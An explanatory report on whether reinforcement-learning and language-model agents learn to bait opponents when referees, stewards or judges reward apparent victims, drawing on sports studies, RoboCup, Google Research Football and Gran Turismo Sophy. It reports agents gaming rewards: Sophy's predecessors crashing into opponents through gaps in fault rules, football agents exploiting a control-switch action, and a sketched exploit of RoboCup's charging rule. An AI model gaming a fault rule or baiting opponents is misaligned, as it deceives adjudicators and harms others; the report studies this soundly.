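# Do AI agents learn to bait opponents when judges or allies reward apparent victims?

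## What baiting is and when a third party makes it pay

Baiting means acting so that an opponent commits a real violation, which a third party then holds against it. Suppose that in a football match, player A shoves player B while the referee is watching the ball elsewhere, and B shoves back. The referee turns round, sees only B's shove and sends B off, so A's team plays on against ten players. If A shoved B in order to get that result, A was baiting.

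Drawing on his own matches, Dick Sawdon Smith wrote in *Retaliate* (Reading Refs, 2009) that a referee very often sees only the retaliation, not the provocation. Local football has no television cameras to show what the referee missed, so the retaliator is often the only one punished. When Sawdon Smith sent off one player for striking an opponent, the player said the opponent had called him a name first. Sawdon Smith could only note the allegation in his report.

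Third parties also influence the outcome of other contests. Stewards hand out penalties in motor racing, players vote on guilt in games such as Werewolf, and states send help to whichever side looks like the victim of an attack. AI agents now play, race and argue in front of such third parties, and some learn from rewards that depend on the ruling. The question is whether these agents learn to bait, and whether they do so only when someone deliberately rewards it or also when the reward is unintended.

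### Baiting and its neighbours

The baiter is the agent that baits, and the target is the opponent it induces to break a rule. An adjudicator is any third party whose verdict affects what the baiter and target get, such as a referee, a steward, a language model acting as judge, a group of voters, or code that checks who was at fault. An ally gives help, rather than a verdict, to the side it believes is the victim. Every adjudicator has a fault rule, which is the rule or model it uses to decide who is to blame. The shove in the opening scene works because the fault rule there is "Punish whoever I saw hit somebody".

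Provocation is baiting by an act that makes the target retaliate, such as A's shove or an insult. In a set-up, the baiter instead arranges a situation in which the target's ordinary behaviour becomes a violation. For example, a driver brakes so that the car behind, following at its usual distance, causes a crash and its driver takes the blame. Ferzan (2013), in *Provocateurs*, a study in the philosophy of criminal law, discusses a similar case from the film *Death Wish*. Charles Bronson's character presents himself as an easy victim so that muggers will attack him and he can fight back. He insults nobody, but arranges a scene in which the muggers behave as they usually do. Ferzan argues that he still has no justification, because he becomes a vigilante and takes over a role that belongs to the state.

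Feigned harm and false accusation also exploit a third party, but they are not baiting because the opponent never commits the violation. Feigned harm is pretending to have suffered a wrong, or exaggerating a slight one, as when a footballer dives. False accusation is blaming an opponent for something it did not do. A careful adjudicator can in principle expose either by checking what happened.

Honest reporting of a real wrong is harder to tell apart from baiting. If B fouls A unprompted and A tells the referee, the violation is real and the report is true. Both are also true when A has baited B. An adjudicator who checks only whether the violation took place will therefore treat the two cases alike. To distinguish them, the adjudicator has to examine what A did beforehand and whether B would have fouled anyway. Some legal fault rules do consider earlier conduct. The Model Penal Code, a template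 for American criminal law, denies the defence of justified deadly force to a person who, with the purpose of causing death or serious injury, provoked the attack in the same encounter.

Human baiters have intentions, but nobody can identify a neural network's purpose with much confidence. A workable test for trained agents is therefore why the behaviour persists. If an agent keeps shoving opponents because earlier shoves led to rulings against them that earned it reward, it has learned to bait, whether or not it intends to.

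Political scientists use "provocation" more broadly than this report does. In *Coercion and Provocation*, the word covers threats and force that raise the target's resolve instead of lowering it, whether or not a third party is watching. In this report, provocation is always a form of baiting, so it always involves an adjudicator or ally whom the baiter wants to influence.

### A payoff model

A small model shows when A's shove is worth it. It is an illustration, not a result from the literature, and its numbers are made up:

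expected gain = q(vG − h) − dP − c

Here q is the chance that the target retaliates, and v is the chance that the adjudicator sees the retaliation. G is what the baiter gains from the ruling, and h is the harm it suffers when the target retaliates. The chance that the adjudicator detects the provocation is d, and the penalty for it is P. The last term, c, is what the baiter gives up by provoking the target, such as effort and position on the pitch.

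If no third party is there to rule, G is zero, which leaves −qh − dP − c, where every term is a loss. A might still shove B out of spite or to put him off his game, but not in order to be shoved back. With a third party, B's retaliation becomes a net gain for A if vG is larger than h.

Suppose q = 0.4, v = 0.9, G = 10, h = 2, d = 0.1, P = 10 and c = 0.5. Retaliation is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, minus 2 for the harm, or 7. It happens four times in ten, so it adds 2.8 on average. Subtracting 1 for the risk of detection and 0.5 for the act leaves the shove with an average gain of 1.3. If the referee catches the shove three times in ten instead of once, the detection term rises to 3 and the shove loses 0.7 on average. The shove breaks even when dP = 2.8 − 0.5 = 2.3, or d = 0.23, so at these values baiting is worthwhile if the referee catches fewer than 23% of provocations.

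With d back at 0.1, the shove breaks even when 7q = 1.5, or when the target retaliates about 21% of the time. For comparison with football, *Cross-cultural differences in retaliation* (Schläpfer, 2024) analysed 230,113 fouls from three seasons of nine professional men's leagues, and counted a retaliation whenever player A fouled B and B then fouled A. A summary of the study by CDDRL, a research centre at Stanford, *Player Retaliation and Referee Sanctioning in Association Football*, gives rates by the player's country that range from 8% for Gabon to 31% for Iceland. In the model, a rate of 8% gives a loss of 0.94 and a rate of 31% gives a gain of 0.67, so whether baiting is worthwhile could depend on the target.

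These rates are at best a rough guide to q. They include fouls that B would have committed on A anyway, from which a baiter gains nothing extra. The relevant measure is the induced violation rate, which is the rise in violations above their normal level. If B would have fouled one time in ten without the shove, the 0.4 in the example falls to 0.3 and the gain falls to 0.6. The data also leave out any provocation that the referee missed, which is the kind a baiter wants. CDDRL mentions Zinedine Zidane's headbutt at the 2006 World Cup, which followed a verbal insult that went unpunished. An insult takes almost no effort and a referee seldom hears it, so c and d are both close to zero.

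Schläpfer's data also suggest that the variables in the formula are not independent. Players retaliate less when the referee shows a yellow card for the original foul, so a baiter who is caught is penalized and also faces a target who is less likely to retaliate. Cameras tend to raise v and d together. In a Premier League match described in Sawdon Smith's article, Rory Delap brought down Shaun Wright-Phillips and lashed out at the ball beneath him. The referee sent Delap off but missed Wright-Phillips kicking back. Television cameras caught both, and a video panel later gave Wright-Phillips the same penalty as Delap, although Wright-Phillips's club argued that Delap had provoked him.

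*Coercion and Provocation* offers one reason a sensible target might take the bait, which is to protect its reputation and honour, since letting an affront pass makes it look weak. Schläpfer found some support for this on the pitch. Players who had committed a foul were less likely to foul again after a retaliation, but only if they came from a culture that values revenge.

*Collusion Among Adversaries* (Malis, 2025) goes further with a formal model in which the target gains from taking the bait. A leader wants to fight a foreign rival but needs support from a third party, which could be her own voters or an allied state. The third party wants to mobilise only if war is coming anyway. The leader first sends the rival a private message, provocative or reassuring, which does not itself reduce her payoff. The rival then decides whether to mobilise, and the third party decides whether to mobilise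 behind the leader. The leader and the rival then each choose whether to attack.

Without messages, a leader bent on war with a mild rival gets the war but not the third party's support, and the rival enters it unprepared. Messages help both leaders. A moderately hostile rival now mobilises exactly when the leader provokes him, so he is ready when the fighting starts. The third party takes his mobilisation as evidence of hostile intent and backs the leader. Malis describes this as the two adversaries colluding to manipulate the third party. In the payoff formula, c is zero, d is low because the message is private, and q is high because mobilising is the rival's best reply. The rival breaks no rule by mobilising, so this is baiting only in the sense that an ally holds the act against him.

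### How an agent might learn to bait

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. In the standard setup, described in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), the agent observes its environment and a policy selects its next action. The policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent knows to what it does. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Training gradually makes actions that led to more reward more likely. A simulated footballer might observe the positions of the players and the referee, choose among running, passing and shoving, and receive a reward of 1 for winning, and it would not need a concept of a referee to learn from this.

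An agent's opponents in training are often copies or past versions of itself, a method that *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls self-play. If a footballer were trained this way, its target would be a copy of its own policy.

Language models fit the same scheme. The model is the policy and the text it writes is the action. A judge scores the text, and training makes high-scoring text more probable. The judge may be a person, a second language model, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict people's preferences. If two models argue and a judge scores them on which behaved better, the score covers the whole exchange, including any outburst. When a model scores well after provoking its opponent's outburst, training therefore also reinforces the remark that provoked it.

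Training may not find baiting even when the tactic has a positive expected gain. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), a work on agents for combat simulation, names two of the difficulties that every such learner faces. The first is exploration, which means trying new actions instead of those that already earn reward. The second is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier decision led to a later reward.

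The shove does badly on both. Suppose an exploring agent shoves an unwatched opponent in one match out of a hundred, and the example's numbers hold with d = 0.1. Only 36% of those shoves lead to a ruling (0.4 × 0.9). A single shove brings +7.5 when everything works and −10.5 when B walks away and the referee catches A. If the chances are independent, the standard deviation is about 4.9, against an average gain of 1.3. The agent would need nearly 60 shoves, or close to 6,000 matches, before the average gain was two standard errors above zero, and this ignores other luck in a football match.

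Delay makes baiting harder to learn. Most algorithms multiply later rewards by a discount factor, which *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains as setting how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones. With a factor of 0.99 per time step, a reward of 10 from a ruling 100 steps after the shove counts for 3.7, which turns the example's gain of 1.3 into a loss of about 1. Even without discounting, the learner has to pick out the shove from everything else it did in those 100 steps.

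In one experiment, language-model agents failed to discover a useful tactic. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, learned to set prices against a rival firm. The training method, GRPO, has a model produce several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Against a scripted rival that answered each move in kind (tit-for-tat), agents that valued future profit learned to hold the price at the monopoly level, while agents that valued only immediate profit undercut the rival.

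When the forward-looking agent then faced a copy of itself, both firms charged a high price, but neither reacted if the other cut its price by 10%, so the cut was profitable. This happened in all three training runs. The agent had learned to avoid punishment but not to punish. Exposing it to cheating during training taught it to match a cut by copying the rival's last price, but not to start a price war. Tabular Q-learning, a much simpler method that keeps a table of how much reward each action has earned in each situation, did learn to punish in the pricing game, though not in a second game about trading.

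Punishing a price cut resembles baiting in that the agent accepts a loss now for a later benefit that depends on someone else's reaction, although it isn't baiting and involves no adjudicator. Language models might learn to bait more easily than agents that must discover it by chance, because the human text they start from is full of people goading one another. That text presumably also describes plenty of price wars, so language models might have the same advantage in learning to punish price cuts.

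### When the target learns as well

So far q has been constant, but a target that also learns will find out that retaliation gets it sent off and will retaliate less, which lowers q. In the example, baiting stops benefiting the baiter once q drops below about 0.21. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the general problem that other learning agents make the environment non-stationary, so the best strategy for one agent shifts as the others change. Self-play makes this acute because every successful bait also trains the copy that fell for it. Baiting could appear early in training and be gone by the end, and an experimenter who tested only the final agent would miss it. It could also come back, because once nobody baits, the target gains nothing from restraint and may start retaliating again.

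A few algorithms try to exploit how an opponent learns, which is usually called opponent shaping. *AI Finds A Way* traces the idea to LOLA, a 2018 method in which each agent calculates how its own actions will alter its opponent's next policy update. A later method, M-FOS, doesn't need an explicit model of the opponent. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies the idea to language models in repeated games, including chicken. In its version of chicken, each player gets 2 if both swerve and −5 if both drive straight. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. A player that could teach its opponent always to swerve would therefore get 3 a round by driving straight. These games have no referee. If someone added one, a shaping agent might keep q high by letting some retaliations succeed, but that is speculation.

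### Three kinds of reward

How much we can learn about baiting from an experiment depends on what the experimenter rewarded. Direct reward gives the baiter a point whenever the target commits a violation, such as a shove. Verdict reward gives the baiter a point whenever the referee rules in its favour, for example by penalising the target. Outcome reward comes only from winning a game in which the referee's rulings can affect the result.

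Under outcome reward, an agent can win by baiting or by any other means, including playing well. If it baits anyway, it has found the tactic without anyone asking for it, which is the evidence that would matter most for agents in ordinary use. Verdict reward can be earned in fewer ways, but they still include feigning harm, accusing falsely, and reporting real fouls that the agent did nothing to cause. A rise in favourable rulings is therefore not enough to show baiting unless somebody also checks that the violations were real and that the agent's conduct caused them.

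If an agent learns to bait when it is rewarded directly for the target's violations, that shows only that it can learn the tactic in that environment against that target. The experimenter has already made the violation the goal, so the agent doesn't have to discover that violations are useful or connect a shove with a victory an hour later. This result may be all that a tester looking for weaknesses in the target needs, but it doesn't show how often the same agent would bait if it were rewarded for winning. Failure under direct reward is more informative, because an agent that can't learn to provoke a shove when every shove is rewarded is unlikely to learn it in the same game from a reward for winning.

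## Diving and foul-drawing in sport and in football simulators

Professional footballers receive something close to outcome reward. They aren't paid for winning free kicks, but free kicks and penalties help win matches, and players have whole careers to learn what makes a referee award one. Most of the good measurements concern diving, which is feigned harm, not baiting. Basketball players who draw real contact from a defender come closer to baiting, and in 2021 the NBA changed the rule that had rewarded them.

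### How often footballers dive

*Receivers Limit the Prevalence of Deception in Humans* (David, Condon and colleagues, 2011) studied ten televised matches from each of six leading professional leagues. A single observer watched every fall, using replays, slow motion and several camera angles, and sorted the falls into three classes. A dive was a deliberate imitation of a tackled player's fall, with little or no contact from an opponent. A tackle was a fall caused by an opponent's contact, legal or not. The third class, in which players slipped or tripped, was excluded from the analysis.

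The observer reclassified ten random falls from every match and chose the same class 99.8% of the time. This shows that the observer was consistent but doesn't establish that the classifications were correct. *Tackling diving*, by Morris and Lewis, gives some reason to trust such judgments. Although its observers were not football professionals, they largely agreed on which players were trying to deceive, and their judgments matched the players' own intentions.

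The 60 matches contained 169 dives and 2,633 falls from tackles, or about three dives and 44 tackle falls a match. Referees gave a free kick for 33% of the dives and 45% of the tackle falls. They punished none of the dives, though if dives are independent, a true punishment rate of up to about 2% would still be compatible with that count. Referees did penalise seven players whom an opponent had knocked over, and showed two of them a yellow card.

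When one dive in three succeeds and none is punished, diving is worthwhile if the free kick is worth more than three times what the player gives up by going down. This condition is easiest to meet near the opponents' goal, where a foul can bring a penalty, and hardest near the player's own goal, where losing the ball is dangerous. Consistent with this, after adjusting for area, players dived twice as often in the zone nearest the opponents' goal as in any zone of their own half, even though referees rewarded a smaller share of dives there. Players also dived more when the score was level, but David and colleagues point out that teams may spend more time level.

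David and colleagues did not record where the referee was standing, which weakens their findings on distance. They assumed that referees stay near the middle of the pitch, so they treated falls in the central zones as close and falls in the two penalty areas as distant. By this measure, referees were three times as likely to reward a close fall as a distant one, whether it came from a dive or a tackle. They also told dives from tackles better at close range, where they rewarded a significantly smaller share of dives than of tackles. The difference was not significant further away. Distance had no significant effect on how often players dived. Because the distant falls were all in penalty areas, referees may also have been reluctant to make a decision that would probably produce a goal.

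The comparison between leagues seems to offer the best evidence that players learn from referees. Ranking the six leagues by the share of dives that referees rewarded gave the same order as ranking them by number of dives. Six leagues can be ordered in 720 ways, so a perfect match would rarely occur by chance. But the correlation doesn't show which way the influence runs. Players may dive more because their referees reward it, or players in some leagues may be better at imitating a tackled fall and so win more free kicks from equally alert referees. Errors in classifying dives could also produce the pattern by themselves. If the observer mistook some real fouls in one league for dives, that league would show both more dives and a higher success rate, because referees reward real fouls more often.

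The study also did not track individual players over time, so it did not observe learning directly. To observe it, researchers would have to change what referees reward and watch how players respond.

### Drawing real contact in basketball

When a defender fouls a basketball player who is shooting, the shooter gets free throws, which are unopposed shots at the basket. Stadium Astro describes how Trae Young of the Atlanta Hawks earned them through a practice usually called "foul-baiting". He got ahead of his defender, who had to sprint to catch up, then stopped suddenly or even jumped backward so that the defender ran into him. As they collided, he threw up a shot while flailing his limbs. The flailing feigned harm by exaggerating the contact, but the collision was real, and referees used to hold it against the defender. Young had set up the collision, turning an ordinary chase into a foul.

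For the 2021–22 season, the NBA changed how its referees treated "overt, abrupt, or abnormal" moves by a player with the ball to draw a foul, according to theScore's *NBA alters rules to limit fouls on 'non-basketball moves'*. The league gave the examples of a shooter sticking out a leg to make contact and a shooter using his spare arm to gain an advantage. Both became fouls by the shooter. Crossing Broad (2021) quotes another example from league officials, in which the shooter leans or launches himself into a defender at an abnormal angle.

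Not all of these moves are baiting. When a shooter kicks a leg into a defender who is standing still, the defender has done nothing wrong, so the old call against him was closer to a successful false accusation. Young's move is different because the defender did run into Young.

Free throws fell as soon as the calls changed. NBC Sports (2021) reported an average of 19.5 a game over the first six days of the new season, the lowest in the league's history and about a tenth below the year before. Defector gives an average of 21.8 for 2020–21, which must be per team to fit the other figures. James Harden, who had averaged 7.3 attempts a game, took a total of nine in his first three games. Bleacher Report found that assistant coaches who had spent years training players to draw fouls were now telling them to play through contact. This change in coaching is better evidence of learning than the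 free-throw totals, because the coaches taught a tactic while referees rewarded it and stopped when the calls changed.

Free-throw totals could have fallen for other reasons. Chowdhary notes in a student paper that the NBA also began to allow more aggressive defence, which would reduce free throws even if shooters kept seeking contact as before. CBS Sports (*NBA offense has plummeted to start 2021-22 season*, 2021) reported that scoring had also dropped and doubted that officiating was the only cause. The league was pleased with the change after two weeks, although Fox Sports (*As NBA watches non-basketball moves, numbers dip a bit*) described the fall in free throws as slight.

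The early drop may not have lasted. Bleacher Report reported that Joel Embiid, the previous season's leader in free-throw attempts, had fallen from 10.7 a game to 8.8. But Basketball Reference's *NBA & ABA Year-by-Year Leaders and Records for Free Throw Attempts* shows that he led the league over the whole of 2021–22 with 12.59 attempts per 36 minutes, slightly more than his 12.45 the year before. Giannis Antetokounmpo led the next three seasons with 13.73, 10.97 and 11.12. One player per season is a poor guide to the league average, and the figures don't show how these players drew their fouls or whether referees had become more lenient. Still, they make it risky to assume that the rule's effect in the first weeks lasted.

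### What sanctions and replays can catch

Football has rules against feigned harm and against at least one kind of provocation. The FA's *Fouls and Misconduct* (2026), part of the laws for the 2026/27 season, requires a yellow card for a player who feigns injury or pretends to have been fouled. The same card applies to a player who provokes a confrontation by deliberately touching the ball after the referee has stopped play. The second rule lets the referee punish the baiter whether or not the target retaliates. But it covers only one act, and the law contains no general offence of inducing an opponent to foul.

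Rules against diving don't deter players if referees don't enforce them, and David and colleagues saw no diver punished in 60 matches. Governing bodies sometimes act after the match. UEFA initially banned the striker Eduardo for two matches after he won a penalty against Celtic with no apparent contact from the goalkeeper, according to FourFourTwo's *Archer's bow supplies clue to diving*.

Another approach is to make feigning injury a disadvantage to the player's team. *On-pitch concussion management*, a study of medical staff in elite football, describes a rule that football's lawmakers introduced for 2024/25. A player who receives treatment must leave the field and wait for the referee's permission to return, which leaves his team a player short. The rule can also disadvantage teams whose players are really injured. In rugby union, medical staff can treat a player while the game continues,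 so feigning an injury gains little.

Video review should help against diving. The observer in the diving study had roughly the same information as a video referee, and identified as dives many falls for which the referee on the pitch had given a free kick. But those matches were played before football introduced video assistant referees, so the study can't show whether players dived less afterward.

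Replays are less useful against drawn contact. A slow-motion replay of Young's sudden stop only shows that the defender ran into him. To blame Young, a reviewer needs a different rule about who is at fault, and the NBA introduced one.

### Google Research Football

*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simulator for reinforcement learning with teams of 11, fouls, yellow and red cards, free kicks and penalties. In a full game, an agent could gain from an opponent's foul as a human player does, by winning a free kick near goal or having an opponent sent off.

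The agent has far fewer ways to draw a foul than a human player does. Each player chooses among 19 actions, which include moving in eight directions, passing, shooting, sprinting, dribbling and a sliding tackle, but not diving or insulting an opponent. The standard opponent is a scripted bot, and nothing in its description suggests that it retaliates. The remaining option is to run with the ball so that a sliding defender hits the ball carrier instead of the ball.

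The simulator's two built-in rewards give agents little reason to draw fouls. The simpler one gives +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. The other adds 0.1 the first time the team has the ball in each of ten regions progressively closer to the opponents' goal. Neither rewards winning a foul directly, so a foul helps only through what happens afterwards. For IMPALA, one of the three learning algorithms they tested, Kurach and colleagues settled on a discount factor of 0.993 per step. At that rate, a goal 1,000 steps after a foul counts for less than a thousandth of its value. A full game lasts 3,000 steps, so most of the benefit of playing against ten men after a sending-off would count for almost nothing.

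The simulator also includes shorter exercises, most of which end as soon as the referee awards a free kick. An agent that drew a foul there would lose its chance to score and get nothing in return, so these exercises would, if anything, teach it to avoid contact.

The agents in the main experiments also received no information about cards. Their input was a set of small maps that marked the two teams, the ball and the active player. *GCS* (2022), a later paper on coordination between agents in the same simulator, lists both teams' yellow and red cards among the raw data, so researchers could add them to the agents' input.

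Agents trained in this simulator do find unintended loopholes. Kurach and colleagues had to remove an action that switched control between players, because agents were using it to hand the game back to the built-in bots. In another experiment, they trained agent A against the bot, then agent B against a frozen copy of A. B beat A by an average of nearly 12 goals but lost narrowly to the bot, which A had beaten by more than four. B had evidently learned to exploit A's particular weaknesses. A habit of reckless tackling would be such a weakness, but Kurach and colleagues reported goals, not fouls, so foul-drawing could have gone unnoticed.

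### RoboCup's automatic referees

RoboCup, an annual robot football competition, includes leagues played entirely in simulation. In the two-dimensional league, according to RoboCup's manual (2024), an automatic referee detects fouls such as pushing, gives the other side a free kick and can show yellow and red cards. Each type of player has a setting for the probability that the referee detects its fouls. An experimenter could therefore vary the chance that a foul goes undetected, which a human baiter has to guess. A human referee judges obstruction, and RoboCup's *Overview* explains that such fouls are hard to judge automatically because they depend on what the players intended.

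The three-dimensional league simulates humanoid robots. *UT Austin Villa* (MacAlpine and Stone, 2016), an account of that year's winning team, describes the league's new automatic rule against charging. When two opponents collide, the referee measures each player's speed toward the other. If a player's speed is above a set threshold, the referee calls a foul and moves that player off the field. The rule exempts a player that has recently touched the ball and two players that charge into each other.

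It looks possible to exploit this rule by having an agent step slowly into the path of an opponent that is running without the ball. The runner is above the threshold and the agent is not, so the runner leaves the field regardless of who caused the collision, and its team is temporarily a player short.

Later changes affected how easily this could work, although that was not their stated purpose. RoboCup (2018) shortened the period over which the referee averages a player's speed from five time steps to three, because the longer average left agents too little time to slow down before a collision. The change also gives a baited opponent more chance to avoid the foul. Under RoboCup (2021), when three or more players were in contact, the referee moved away one player from the team with more robots in the group. An agent could in principle have had an opponent removed by walking into two who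 were already touching. Under the same rules, a human referee gave a free kick against teams whose robots crouched with their legs splayed where opponents might trip over them.

The 2026 competition moved to a new simulator based on the MuJoCo physics engine, and RoboCup (2026) rewrote much of the rulebook. It removed the rule about groups of touching players, but the charging rule still refers to the 2016 foul model. Another rule limits how long a player may keep the ball while an opponent is within a set distance. If that distance were short, a defender could turn a legal dribble into a foul by walking closer. The default is now 50 metres on a pitch 55 metres long, so an opponent is nearly always within range and has little to gain by approaching. RoboCup (2025) had already changed the settings so that the foul would apply even with no opponent near the dribbler.

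The 2026 rules also forbid "unnatural behaviors that exploit weaknesses of the simulation", a clause absent from the 2021 list of unfair practices. Teams that break it face disqualification. Organisers might well apply it to agents that stepped in front of runners to get those runners removed, which would give a team good reason not to publish the tactic.

These rulebooks, MacAlpine and Stone, and Kurach and colleagues don't describe any agent that learned to draw fouls. The 2016 champions' design probably explains why their agents didn't. The agents learned low-level walking and kicking skills, but hand-written rules decided which opponents to mark. No learning algorithm used the referee's subsequent decisions to choose where players stood.

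Researchers could easily check for foul-drawing without training any agents. Teams have to release their programs after the competition, and MacAlpine and Stone played 1,000 games against each of the eight other entries. Counting charging fouls in games like these would show whether any team's opponents foul unusually often. Crowded play or clumsy opponents could also produce a high count, so the next step would be to replay the same situations with the suspected agent standing somewhere else.

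## Gran Turismo Sophy and the race stewards

Gran Turismo Sophy is a reinforcement learning agent that races cars in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. Sony AI, Sony's research company, began the project in 2020 with help from Polyphony Digital, the game's developer. By October 2021, four Sophy cars could beat a team of four of the world's best players. Under RoboCup's charging rule, fault depends on measured speeds, but human stewards judge fault in top-level Gran Turismo races, so Sony AI had to train Sophy without a precise written rule for fault.

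Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) explain in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* that stewards review each incident immediately and decide which drivers, if any, to penalise. The game then makes a penalised car slow to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track. Stewards tolerate a little accidental contact, but beyond that the rules are ambiguous and much depends on context, such as the contact's immediate effect on the cars. Their decisions can be contentious. Harrison-Lord (2026) reports in *Gran Turismo World Series Nations Cup* that Takuma Miyazono, one of the four players who raced Sophy in 2021, won a race in Singapore after a controversial last-lap incident that the stewards judged to be hard racing.

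The version of Sophy that learned to drive alone on the track drove for more than 45,000 hours, too many for a steward to watch. The game data showed when the agent's car had touched another, but not whether the contact deserved a penalty, so the researchers had to set their own penalties for collisions.

The rest of the reward encouraged speed. The agent earned points for each metre of progress along the track, and more for gaining ground on any opponent between 20 metres behind it and 40 metres ahead. It lost points when such an opponent gained ground on it. Without the points for gaining or losing ground, an agent behind a fast car learned to follow it instead of risking a pass.

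### From penalising contact to penalising fault

Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes the collision penalties the team tried. The researchers first penalised the agent for every collision, whoever caused it. The agent became too cautious, sometimes braking around opponents or giving way when they approached. This caution made sense because the penalty was the same even when the stewards would have blamed the other driver, but human opponents could have learned to exploit it. To show the effect more clearly, the researchers trained another agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled off to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove on alone.

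The researchers next tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They didn't have enough labelled collisions to train a classifier to predict which car was to blame, so they wrote rules by hand, based on the limited data they had and on conversations with stewards.

Every version of these rules produced an agent that found ways to hit opponents without a penalty. Wurman and colleagues add that as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. Just over a week before the first public event, in July 2021, the agents raced some of Polyphony Digital's best drivers. The agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way, and blocked too aggressively when opponents tried to pass. The feedback was that this driving would get the agents thrown out of the event.

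Sony AI traces this conduct to loopholes in the reward but doesn't describe the individual loopholes. The main change in the final week was to combine a small penalty for any contact with larger ones for worse collisions:

| Penalty | When the agent pays it | Size before weighting | Does a car hit from behind pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | It touches another car | 1 | Yes |
| Rear-end | It hits a car in front | Square of the difference in velocity | No |
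| Unsporting collision (Circuit de la Sarthe only) | It rear-ends or sideswipes a car on a straight, or collides in a curve without having been rear-ended | 1 | No |

The speed difference was squared, so running into a car at twice the difference quadrupled the penalty. The third penalty applied only on the Circuit de la Sarthe, the Le Mans track, where the cars exceed 300 km/h. Raising the any-collision penalty there had made the agent drive timidly again.

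The small penalty applied to every collision, even when the agent avoided the other two penalties. The same kind of penalty had made the agent timid in the first tests. Sony AI says this didn't happen again because the agent by then drove better around other cars and had trained against a better set of opponents. When Wurman and colleagues later retrained agents without parts of the collision penalty, the agents became notably more aggressive, and stewards and test drivers found them much too unsportsmanlike.

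An agent can't avoid a penalty for all contact by making another car appear at fault, but such a penalty also punishes the victim of a collision. Penalising only the car at fault spares the victim, but only if the rule identifies the culprit correctly. The same problem arises in simulated road traffic, where *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) penalises only the car at fault, which it identifies from the cars' relative positions.

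### The races of 2021

In the July event, the agents received two collision infractions and one warning, while the human drivers received one infraction. The humans won 86 points to 70. Sony AI then enlarged the network and improved the training, including the choice of opponents, and Sophy won the October rematch 104 points to 52. In the Sarthe race, which had the most incidents that day, Sophy's team received two penalties for excessive contact, and the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

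These numbers are too small to show which side drove more cleanly. Neither account includes what led to the humans' infractions, so neither account is evidence that Sophy induced any of them.

### How training opponents changed the agent's conduct

Sony AI also tested how much an agent's conduct depends on the opponents it trains against. The researchers trained five agents from scratch against each of three populations. The baseline population mixed the game's built-in drivers with well-behaved earlier agents, as in Sophy's training for October. The second consisted only of built-in drivers, and the third only of earlier agents prone to causing accidents. Teams of four then raced the October Sophy at Sarthe, and the researchers recorded each team's score and how many collisions it might have caused.

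The baseline agents did best on both measures. Agents trained only against built-in drivers scored moderately and were responsible for many collisions, which Sony AI attributes to a lack of variety in their opponents' behavior. Agents trained against aggressive opponents kept away from other cars and weren't competitive. Sony AI calls this a kind of "learned helplessness", because the agents had learned that being near an opponent was likely to end in a collision.

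This resembles the agent that pulled over, although the cause is different. An agent's expected loss from staying close to an opponent is roughly the chance of a collision times the loss a collision would cause. The very large penalties increased that loss, while the aggressive opponents made collisions more likely, so in both cases the agent did better by keeping away. An agent with a reputation for crashing could therefore gain room on the track without any steward ruling in its favour, which would be intimidation rather than baiting.

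More recent work on drones also found that the mix of opponents matters. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained racing drones against a league of their own past versions and policies trained by other methods. Some of these opponents had never learned to take account of other drones and often flew into them. The league-trained drones had half as many collisions as drones trained alone, and their average simulated lap was only 0.03 seconds slower. Racing reckless opponents didn't make them overly cautious, perhaps because the league also contained careful ones. But drones and cars differ in too many ways for this result to settle why Sophy's variants became so cautious.

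Geles and colleagues also found that four drone policies that had learned together avoided one another almost perfectly, but when each policy raced copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average. A test for baiting has a similar problem, since an agent may behave differently toward opponents it didn't train with.

### Escaping blame is not shifting it

Sophy's predecessors exploited a fault rule to escape blame. When the agent avoided a penalty under Sony AI's rules, nobody else received it. The episode is good evidence that an agent can find gaps in a fault rule without being asked to, but it doesn't show an agent baiting, which would mean exploiting the rule to get an opponent blamed.

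Wurman and colleagues come closest to describing baiting when they explain why Sophy couldn't train only against copies of itself. A human entering a difficult corner may brake a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would. If Sophy is following and doesn't allow for this, it hits the human's car and receives the penalty. They point out that in chess or Go, one player's poor choice can't get the other penalised. The human in their example brakes early by mistake, but a driver who did so on purpose would be baiting Sophy. Sophy was trained against varied opponents partly to prevent such collisions.

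Sophy could conceivably have learned to do this to others. As the table shows, a car hit from behind received only the small any-collision penalty. If the car behind lost ground after the impact, the car in front would also gain points for pulling away from it. The earlier hand-written rules did not penalize all contact, so the tactic might have gone unpenalized under them. But the baiter would risk losing control, which even a small bump from behind can cause.

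Sophy's reward also contained no term for opponents' penalties, the main gain a human would hope for from baiting an opponent in this way. The training code published with the paper calculates rewards from successive observations of the game and has no step at which a steward rules on a collision. In the payoff model, G was close to zero. Adding stewards to the simulation might not have changed much, because Sophy acted ten times a second with a discount factor of 0.9896. At that rate, ground gained a minute after a collision was discounted to about 0.2% of its value.

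In the October race, Sophy seemed not to take opponents' penalties into account. Wurman and colleagues observed that it tried aggressively to pass an opponent that still had a penalty to serve, whereas a strategic human might wait and pass easily once the game forced that car to slow down. Sophy probably couldn't tell that the opponent had a penalty, since the inputs listed in the paper don't include penalties. Because it didn't wait to benefit from a penalty its opponent already had, it is unlikely to have learned to cause one.

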